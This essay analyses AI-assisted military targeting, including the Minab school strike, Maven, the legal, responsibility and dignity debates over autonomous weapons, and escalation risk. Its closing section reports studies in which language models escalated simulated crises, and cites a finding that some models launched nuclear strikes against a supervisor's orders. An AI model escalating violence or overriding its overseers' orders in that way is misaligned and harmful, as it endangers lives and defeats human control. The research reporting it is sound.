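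The role of AI is in dispute. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. People involved in the Pentagon's review later told Bloomberg that the Maven software played a larger part. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked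 to staff cuts.

I think these accounts are more compatible than they seem. Analysts may have failed to correct the record years ago, and Maven may then have moved the bad record to the top of a list within minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

That person may even have been conscientious. According to Albergotti, reviewers who did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Their approval would have been sincere but worth very little, because they would have been checking the software's recommendation against the same record that had produced it.

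### How many mistakes get through

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review at once and some of the list was years old. But a simple model shows how volume and review time interact.

Suppose that software proposes N targets a day, some of them wrongly, and that the army strikes every target its reviewers approve. Suppose also that longer reviews miss fewer mistakes, so that the chance of missing one after t minutes is e<sup>−t/10</sup>, where e is about 2.718. The number of wrongful strikes per day is N × (error rate) × e<sup>−t/10</sup>. I invented the ten-minute scale, and the error rate I use is the 10% that +972 alleged for Lavender.

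Five officers who each review for six hours a day have 1,800 minutes between them. The last three rows of the table divide those minutes equally among the nominations. The final column assumes that 30% of the mistakes, like the one at Minab, can't be detected from the material the reviewers see.

| Nominations per day | Time per review | Wrong targets nominated | Wrongful strikes | Wrongful strikes if 30% of mistakes are invisible |
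|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 seconds | 30 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| 600 | 3 minutes | 60 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| 300 | 6 minutes | 30 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| 60 | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

One officer spending 20 seconds on each nomination could clear the whole list in an hour and forty minutes, but would stop only one wrongful strike out of thirty. With a fixed staff, doubling the nominations from 300 to 600 multiplies the wrongful strikes by 2.7, because there are more mistakes and officers have less time to find each one. Cutting the list to 60 almost eliminates the visible mistakes. Officers cannot find the invisible ones however long they look, and these account for nearly all of the two wrongful strikes a day in the last row.

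By the same arithmetic, better software can save more lives than review by a busy officer, which is awkward for supporters of human review. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, 300 nominations with no review would produce three wrongful strikes, compared with the 16.5 that get past a six-minute review of the worse software. But an army would have to know that the 1% figure was true, and a test that scored the software against an outdated database would have counted the school at Minab as a correct target.

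### Speed and jammed links

Militaries sometimes have good reason to leave people so little time to decide. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and comes into view 20 kilometres away arrives in about 67 seconds. A crew that debates each missile could lose the ship, so people have to make the decision earlier, when they switch on the defences.

Attackers have much more time when the target is a building. The compound at Minab had been in the same place for decades, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and speed has military value if the enemy would otherwise move its launchers or repair its radars. But any hurry over the compound came from the plan to hit so many targets at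 once.

Smaller staffs add to the pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Some of those two thousand surely did clerical work that is no longer needed, but others might have noticed signs of civilians near a target, such as a playground.

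Jamming creates a different pressure to move more of the decision on board the drone, most visibly in Ukraine. Remotely piloted drones depend on radio links, and both armies there jam them. When the link fails, a drone can abort the attack, continue to the target its pilot had already chosen, or search for a target itself. The machine takes over the choice of whom to attack only in the last case.

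Jamming is therefore a good argument for software that can follow a chosen truck through the final seconds of flight, but a much weaker one for letting a drone search for its own targets. Both sides have also used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Following a chosen target and finding a new one are technically similar, however, because software that can find the same truck again after losing sight of it can probably find another truck.

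How far Ukraine and Russia have gone is less clear than much of the commentary implies. Kateryna Stepanenko's 2025 report for the Institute for the Study of War, which Kahn and colleagues cite, is titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, but it is more than a year old and drone technology changes quickly. Some people who build these systems are uneasy. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the danger that Minab exposed is familiar in semi-autonomous warfare.

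### What might help

The most direct remedy is to slow down. After the Patriot shootdowns, American commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The order was sensible, but it is weak evidence of how well slowing down works, because Baghdad fell a week after the last shootdown and the crews had few chances to repeat the mistake.

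In theory, shorter lists have the strongest case. In the table they help more than longer reviews, because they reduce the number of mistakes and leave more time to find the rest. They also have the largest military drawback, since a smaller list means fewer strikes on real targets. I know of no army that has publicly tested this trade-off.

Independent evidence is the only one of these remedies that can catch the mistakes in the table's last column. At Minab, it was easy to find. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts now want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would use more AI to give people more control. It should work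 well for schools and hospitals that appear on maps, but badly for a family that moved into an empty house last week. It would also need to keep false alarms low, because an officer who sees fifty a day will learn to dismiss them without checking.

Training has the best experimental support, but that support is weaker than it looks. West Point cadets made fewer than half as many automation errors as the public, and the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and background in AI. However, the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and may have been more careful before they arrived. They also took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot prove training made the difference.

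In the earlier experiment, people who knew a little about the AI relied on it most, so an afternoon's training on a targeting system could make officers trust it more without making them better at catching its mistakes. Drawing on the Patriot cases, the Army Research Laboratory's team told the army to re-examine how much expertise crews need and to design the automation around effective operator control, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

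An army could test whether its reviewers are making real decisions by putting known mistakes into its target lists, with a safeguard to stop any strike on them, and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airport security managers run a similar test when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray feed and record how many the screeners catch.

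## Law, responsibility and dignity: must a person decide each killing?

Planting known mistakes in a target list would test how well officers decide, but it would not explain why an officer has to decide. If software one day made fewer mistakes than the people who check it, an army could reasonably ask why it still needs them. Supporters of human authority give three main answers: the law of war demands a kind of judgement that machines lack, somebody has to be held responsible for each death, and a machine cannot recognise the worth of the person it kills.

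Whether the law requires a person to decide each killing depends on how well machines perform, while objections based on responsibility and dignity are meant to apply however good machines get. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), objections of this kind were gaining prominence among opponents of these weapons, since it is fairly easy to imagine a machine obeying the law in some settings, such as defending a ship against attacking aircraft.

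### The judgement that the law requires

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, made an early case on legal grounds. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued that the law of war already contains an implicit requirement for human judgement. The campaign group Human Rights Watch has added detailed claims about what machines cannot do. Together they give an argument like this:

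1. An attacker must apply distinction and proportionality to the facts at the time of the attack.
2. Applying these rules takes contextual judgement, such as reading a stranger's intentions or weighing civilian deaths against a military gain.
3. Machines lack this judgement and will probably go on lacking it.
4. So a weapon that selects and engages its own targets cannot reliably obey the law, and a person must decide on each attack.

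A commander might make this judgment in advance and release the weapon only where nothing important is likely to change. Defenders of autonomous weapons suggest using them against isolated targets in deserts, in submarine warfare and to intercept rockets. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replies that weapons rarely stay in such places. Supporters of cluster munitions used to give the example of a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies fired them into populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. That history is good reason to distrust promises of limited use, though not every weapon spreads beyond its original setting. Navies, for example, have had automatic guns for decades and still use them mostly against missiles.

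Maciej Zając, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, doubts that the law requires any particular kind of thinking. In *No Right To Mercy* (2020), he argues that a process that consistently reaches the verdicts legal experts would reach must be responding to the considerations that matter in law. It would then make no sense to call its decisions arbitrary just because a machine made them.

Asaro answers that the rules of war are nothing like the rules of chess. Under ICRC guidance, a civilian becomes a lawful target by joining in the fighting only if their actions do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and are intended to help one side against the other. A man carrying a crate of shells out of a barn may be supplying a gun crew or getting explosives away from his children, and camera footage would look the same in both cases.

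Proportionality is harder still. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports a distinction between the easy problem of choosing the munition that will kill the fewest children near a school and the hard problem of deciding whether the target justifies any attack there.

Zając's point works well for the easy problem, because investigators can count the dead and compare. For the hard problem, the usual legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would have done. Researchers could put a case to fifty commanders and see whether a machine agreed with them, but if the commanders split evenly, the machine would have no right answer to match.

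Of the arguments for requiring a human decision, the claim that machines lack judgement is the one technical progress is most likely to weaken. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that it was "not credible to assume a solution will be found" to the problem of replicating human judgement about who is a lawful target. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, repeats examples from 2012 of things a robot could not recognise, such as insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles. Ordinary AI models can now recognise a funeral in a photograph, but a drone might not be able to do so at dusk, through smoke, with an enemy trying to fool it.

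Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes a more recent example, in which a scholar tested an AI model that, according to the report, an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only made the model more confident. This failure is significant, but one model's error does not prove that every later model will make it.

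### Arkin's robots without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His paper *A Roboticist's Perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire in cases of doubt. It may have better sensors, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person. It feels no fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report any crimes it saw them commit.

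Arkin's design for such a robot includes an "ethical governor", a program that stands between the decision to fire and the weapon. It applies two tests:

- Does any prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement apply? If so, the robot does not fire.
- Has a human commander given an order that requires this attack? If not, the robot does not fire.

The robot can fire only when an order exists and no prohibition applies. This structure is sensible, but it relies on the robot's description of the scene. If the recognition software labels a funeral as a gathering of fighters, the description will contain no civilians and the governor will allow the attack. Arkin acknowledges that legal rules are abstract, open to interpretation and sometimes in conflict. In 2017 he called the field very young and put battlefield use "a decade or two away".

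Most of his six advantages don't require the machine to make the decision. As Sharkey points out, better sensors and faster analysis can serve a human commander. A robot can report war crimes without being armed. Freedom from self-preservation doesn't require autonomy either, since the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is already out of danger and can wait.

Arkin has a real case on the remaining factors, which are anger, stress and wishful perception. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, overruled a computer that was right. But Human Rights Watch replies that feelings also restrain people. It cites research by a retired US Army Ranger, which found a resistance to killing so strong that many soldiers would die before overcoming it. Removing emotion would therefore prevent some massacres but also some acts of restraint, and Arkin predicts the balance between them without having measured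 it.

### What evidence would settle it

Aron Dombrovszki, a Hungarian philosopher, treats the matter as an empirical question. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) criticises a double standard in favour of self-driving cars. City traffic also takes judgement, for instance when a police officer waves cars through a junction, yet many of the philosophers who expect cars to overcome human weaknesses think weapons never will. The comparison is fair up to a point, but other drivers mostly want a car to understand what they are doing, whereas a fighter dressed as a farmer is trying to hide it.

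A useful experiment would give the same scenes to soldiers, to a machine, and to soldiers with the machine's advice. The scenes would need to include people surrendering, wounded fighters, decoys, and places the developers had never seen. Someone would also have to establish independently who was in each scene, because the military's records can be wrong, as they were at Minab.

The experiment would also have to be large. If a machine's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no wrongful attack in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 trials without a wrongful attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such trials, and the result would hold only until the enemy changed tactics.

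Even with good data, comparing error rates would not be enough. A machine with half the soldiers' error rate would wrongly kill more people if an army used it for four times as many attacks. A machine with a better average record could also commit worse acts. Zając imagines a robot that commits fewer crimes overall than Canadian soldiers but might shoot a toddler, which a Canadian soldier would never do on purpose. He thinks the law should prohibit weapons capable of rare but extraordinarily harmful acts. It would be difficult to prove that a machine was incapable of them.

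If the evidence ever favoured the machines, the legal argument would count against a ban. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that a campaign built on machines' failure to distinguish civilians implies that the weapons become acceptable once they can. Sharkey still finds the technical argument the most convincing one for a ban. It may well be the best argument for now but a poor one for a treaty that has to last fifty years, because machines could improve in that time.

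### Who answers for the death

The argument about responsibility begins with a case. An aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but not one that could justify the act. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try, and concludes that there is nobody:

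1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander who sent the weapon did not control its choices either.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argues that respect requires someone to be answerable for a killing. He says that killing people with nobody accountable treats them like vermin, and that their families deserve to know who was responsible and why. Critics quoted by Human Rights Watch reply that it would be a mistake to give up real reductions in harm to satisfy a principle that there must always be a human to blame. If autonomous weapons killed ten civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed thirty, the principle would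 still favour using soldiers, and twenty more civilians would die.

Supporters can answer that punishment deters, and that without it the ten would soon become fifty. That could be true, but it makes the principle depend on a forecast about casualties, and a reader who doubts the forecast is left with only the appeal to respect. Sparrow accepts that any war includes some accidental deaths for which nobody can justly be blamed, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal result.

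Sparrow compares a learning machine to a child who has left home, and its designers to parents we no longer blame for what the child does. The comparison is lenient on arms manufacturers, who, unlike parents, design their machines for combat and sell them to air forces. A company that knowingly sells a weapon whose choices it cannot predict is responsible at least for the sale.

But victims would struggle to hold it liable in court. Human Rights Watch explains that American law largely shields military contractors who follow government specifications and disclose known dangers, and that a lawsuit would be slow, costly and dependent on experts. These obstacles are serious, but legislators created many of them and could remove them.

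### The commander who accepts the risk

Armies usually say the commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, just as an artillery officer is responsible when a shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this reasoning fits a weapon that misses, but not one that chooses its own targets. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough that adults do not control each shot, yet too immature to be blamed.

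That comparison supports his opponents' view more than his own. International criminal law makes it a war crime to enlist children under fifteen or use them to fight. The adults are responsible for sending an armed child to fight, whether or not they could control what happened next. A commander can likewise be held responsible for releasing an unpredictable weapon.

How much blame the commander bears depends on what testing has shown. An officer who sends a weapon into a town knowing that one in fifty of its targets is a civilian is reckless, and one who never asked about the tests is negligent. If the tests were thorough, the limits on time and place were sensible, and the weapon still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no person deserves blame, but the same is true when a well-made shell has a hidden defect.

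Sparrow would say that the shell did not choose its victim, but he admits that the sense in which a machine "could" have chosen otherwise is somewhat mysterious. He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons, and aims his argument at far more sophisticated ones. A munition that dives on the first radar signal it recognises therefore leaves no responsibility gap of the kind he describes. The gap would open as machines became more independent, so his argument could grow stronger while the legal argument grew weaker.

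Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch correctly argues that this doctrine suits machines badly. A machine has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent, and nobody can punish it. But prosecutors need the doctrine only if they treat the machine as a subordinate. They can instead treat it as a weapon, in which case the commander's own duties of precaution apply.

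The harder problem is that a breach of those duties may not be a crime. The gravest offences involve intent or knowledge, such as deliberately targeting civilians or knowingly launching an attack that would harm them disproportionately. A careless launch could therefore be unlawful even if nobody can be imprisoned for it.

State responsibility partly fills this gap. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and Human Rights Watch notes that states owe victims reparation even where no one has committed a crime. Reparation can include compensation and guarantees against repetition. A family could in principle receive an apology and money without proving what any officer intended. Human Rights Watch reasonably objects that compensation alone is not accountability, since it assigns no moral blame, but this objection applies equally to an ordinary bombing in which the pilot made an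 honest mistake.

Other philosophers would assign the blame in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept a prestigious office by agreeing to answer for whatever the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would instead use the military chain of command, where people already share responsibility. The volunteer's consent makes punishment less unfair, but a bereaved family may see only someone paid to take the blame. Sharing responsibility along the chain seems better, provided that each person answers for a decision they made, such as approving the weapon, choosing the area or setting the time limit.

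Few people want to put the machine itself on trial. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that moves us, and that a machine of that kind would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then risk a person's life, which is one of the things it was built to avoid. Engineers could rewrite a machine's software to prevent further crimes, which is another purpose of punishment, but this would be repair rather than punishment, and Human Rights Watch remarks that it would probably leave victims who want justice unsatisfied.

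Putting a person back in the process doesn't guarantee that someone can fairly take the blame. Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that the same question of who is responsible arises when a pilot relies on an AI to tell friend from foe. An officer who approves a wrong target through automation bias has at least failed to check, but one whose only evidence came from the software has a better excuse, and the responsibility moves back to whoever designed the procedure.

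### The worth of the person killed

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, put the dignity argument before the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as its expert on unlawful killings. According to a summary by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), Heyns called it an "overriding consideration" whether machines may decide to use lethal force at all. If the answer is no, then no level of technical competence can justify the weapons. Asaro and Human Rights Watch take the same view, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

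1. Killing a person respects their dignity only if whoever decides on it can grasp what that person's life is worth.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a victim, the machine makes the decision and no person does.
4. So the killing violates the victim's dignity, even if it is lawful and accurate.

Zając objects that hardly any soldier in history has met the standard of the opening premise. Soldiers fight for pay, adventure or comradeship, or from fear of punishment, and nobody can inspect their thoughts when they fire. In his view, enemies have a right only to certain treatment, which the law of war already sets out, so a soldier who despises the enemy but accepts every surrender and spares every civilian has violated nobody's rights.

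Three American philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, tried to answer this objection with a thought experiment about a soldier who is a sociopath. He follows every rule of war but cannot see another person's suffering as a reason for anything. If sending him to fight troubles us, they argue, then so should sending a machine. Zając suspects that we are troubled because we expect a real sociopath to break the rules eventually, even though the thought experiment assumes he never will. Dombrovszki adds that, by the same argument, it would also be wrong to use self-driving cars, which may have to choose who lives.

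A better defence is that human soldiers *can* recognise the worth of an enemy, even if most don't at the time, so there is always a chance of mercy. Zając considers this the only argument from dignity that does not reduce to another argument, but still finds it too weak to justify a ban. His example is General Ulysses Grant, who watched Confederate troops flee across a bridge near the end of the American Civil War and "had not the heart" to turn the artillery on them. Grant expected to capture them soon, but his mercy left them free to fight his men over the following week in some of the most desperate combat of the war.

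Zając concludes that mercy from low-ranking soldiers usually does more harm than good, at least if they are fighting for a just cause. That condition matters because a treaty also has to bind the aggressor's army, where a soldier who lets someone go may be saving a person who should never have been attacked. A commander could program a machine to spare anyone who runs away, but not to make an exception that nobody had planned.

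The least disputed premise is that machines cannot grasp the worth of a life. Zając replies that conduct matters more than understanding, so if a robot consistently protects civilians, it makes no practical difference that it feels nothing while doing so. This will not persuade anyone who agrees with Human Rights Watch that how a decision is made matters as well as its result. The premise is also about machines rather than dignity, so the argument would not apply to a future machine with real understanding.

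The claim that the machine *decides* is much weaker. On the ICRC's view, whoever launches the weapon has already made the decision to attack. Heyns would reply that this person is psychologically absent from the killing. Heyns (2017) describes autonomous weapons as a further step in the depersonalisation that began with remote-controlled drones. But if the machine is enough of an agent to take over the decision, it is odd to say that it treats its victims as objects in the same way a mine does. If it is only a mechanism, the decision still belongs to a person, who made it early and with too little information.

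### What dignity means, and what else offends it

Supporters of the dignity argument often draw on Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth beyond any price because they can govern themselves by moral principles. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a post on an ICRC blog, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop (2018) objects that this reasoning applies to every lethal weapon, not only autonomous ones. Pop argues that if dignity comes from our capacity to make our own choices, then every weapon that kills destroys that capacity equally, whether it is a rifle or a robot.

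Pop then considers another meaning of dignity. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes modern dignity as the high rank of a nobleman extended to everyone, so being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. But then being killed by a virus or a bear would also be an insult, which seems absurd. Someone would still have to explain why an intelligent machine must rank below a human being.

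The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complains that campaigners use the word "dignity" to express disgust without giving a reason. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he defines a violation of dignity as a violation of certain basic rights, which protect people from severe humiliation, for example, or from being used purely as a tool for someone else's purposes. In his view, autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread of an unpredictable machine overhead. But Sharkey notes that people can feel the same dread beneath a remotely piloted drone.

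Birnbacher leaves soldiers out, arguing that they are players in the game of war. Zając rightly rejects this. Soldiers may be lawful targets, but it is still wrong to kill them by treachery or with needless suffering, so it could also be wrong to kill them by machine.

Comparing an autonomous weapon with older ways of killing shows how much of the argument applies only to machines. The answers below are inferences from the arguments above.

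| What kills | Does anyone consider this victim? | Is mercy possible at the last moment? | Who can answer for the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buried landmine | No | No | Whoever laid it |
| A shell fired at a map reference | Often not | No | The commander |
| A soldier who hates the enemy | Yes, with contempt | Yes, but it is unlikely | The soldier, and perhaps the commander |
| An autonomous weapon hunting people | No | Only if someone is watching and can stop it | Whoever launched it |

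The landmine is the existing weapon most like an autonomous one, and supporters of the dignity argument can accept the comparison. Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill, and most states have banned them. Artillery is harder for these supporters to explain. A crew shelling a trench ten kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it and cannot call back the shell, yet few opponents of autonomous weapons want to abolish artillery. They can reply that the crew chose that trench at that moment. This is a real difference, but it concerns how closely a person directs the force, which is the question of human control again.

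Human involvement can make a killing more degrading. A hateful soldier who mocks his victim before shooting knows that he is killing a human being, and that knowledge is part of what makes the act so ugly. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) raises the possibility that a more precise machine that killed at once might be an improvement in dignity, because imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in agony.

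Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend human dignity but are "not unique in this respect", and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) argues that opponents need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity, and that they have struggled to agree on one. That may ask too much, since a wrong can justify a ban even if other weapons share it, but opponents still need to explain why the same wrong is tolerable in artillery.

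### What each argument would forbid

None of these arguments shows that a person must decide every killing, everywhere and forever. The legal argument supports a ban until tests show that a machine obeys the law at least as well as soldiers in the same conditions. The ban could end much earlier in places like the open sea than in crowded towns. It would also cover weapons aimed at objects, because the law protects objects such as schools and buses, and because civilians may be beside a lawful target.

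The argument from responsibility also supports a conditional ban. The ban would forbid any weapon so unpredictable that no informed person could honestly accept the risk of launching it, and would require a named commander to accept that risk for every other weapon. It would become permanent only if Sparrow were right that humans can never be blamed for what sufficiently independent machines do, and the case of the knowing commander gives good reason to doubt that. The target makes little difference to this argument, because a death needs an explanation whether the weapon was programmed to target soldiers or trucks.

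Only the dignity argument would support a permanent ban, which is why Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put it first. Its premises are also the most disputed. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues for a ban because the weapons are wrong in themselves, but he concedes that the case for allowing autonomous targeting in some settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

The dignity argument does not apply to a gun that shoots down an uncrewed missile. Heyns sets aside attacks on objects, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy in some defensive weapons aimed at objects while restricting it in lethal ones. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people draws a similar line. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports such a ban but warns that it would not be enough.

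The line between targeting people and targeting objects is hard to maintain because many military objects have people inside them. A munition that targets radar trucks kills the driver without any person or machine having considered the driver. If dignity forbids a machine to target a soldier on foot, defenders of the dignity argument must also forbid machine attacks on crewed vehicles, or explain why a soldier loses that protection inside one.

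## Escalation, mass killing and soldiers who can refuse

Autonomous weapons might make the world more dangerous even if an army used them only against lawful targets and named a commander to answer for each strike. In a crisis, they could act so fast that leaders had no time to stop a war. A small group could use them to kill on a scale that usually takes an army. A ruler who owned enough of them would depend less on the consent of soldiers. More accurate targeting removes none of these dangers, and it makes the danger of mass killing by a small group worse.

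### How an incident could become a war

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats that are allowed to fire in self-defence. One boat mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots at the nearest enemy vessel. The enemy's boats return fire, as their rules allow. Shore batteries then detect an attack by several boats and fire on all of them. Every target is military and no civilian is hurt, but the two countries are now fighting a battle that neither government chose.

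Neither navy could have tested for this, because each keeps its software secret from the other. Each program may behave sensibly alone but badly when it interacts with the other.

Speed then removes the chance to correct the mistake. If each response is 20% larger than the one before, ten exchanges multiply the force in use by about six. If officials take six hours over each response, those exchanges last two and a half days, which leaves time for the two governments to talk by phone. If software responds every 30 seconds, all ten exchanges are over in five minutes.

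Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. A five-second pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall. Paul Scharre has warned of a similar "flash war", but nobody can halt two navies the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once. Requiring a person to approve each response would create a pause, though the person would have to use it well, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm.

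Removing crews can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The risk of escalation is therefore a weak argument against uncrewed machines in general, but a much stronger one against machines that choose how to respond.

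An AI system could cause an incident without using a weapon. American and Chinese security experts warn that one could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also exploring the use of language models as advisers. The best-known early experiment on what such models recommend under pressure is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It tested five models, all now obsolete: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional nations for 14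 one-day turns. Every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran ten simulations per model in each of three settings, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at first, even in the neutral setting, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral setting rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern an observer could have used to predict it. All the models built up their armed forces.

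Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat in the neutral setting, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any setting. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7% of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between GPT-4-Base and the other models is good evidence that later training restrains a model, though Rivera and colleagues point out that people can undo such training. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2025) reported similar risks in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

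In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible was told that this was an accident.

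At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had just described its strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets.

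GPT-5.2 also escalated more often under a deadline, crossing the tactical threshold in all of its games with one and in 17% of its games without. A buyer who tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it too cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

### What a simulation can show

A later test seems to contradict these results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country in charge and the wording, and collected about 380,000 responses, five for each prompt. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

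Part of the difference arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 choices by the two sides combined. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>) would include at least one nuclear strike. That is only half of Payne's figure, so the design of the games must matter too.

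In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe moves in their own words. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature of their design made the difference.

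Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to fight to deter enemies, and officials discuss their doubts in private. Public text therefore contains much more about how to escalate than about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie also insist that games between models provide evidence about models but little about what human leaders would do.

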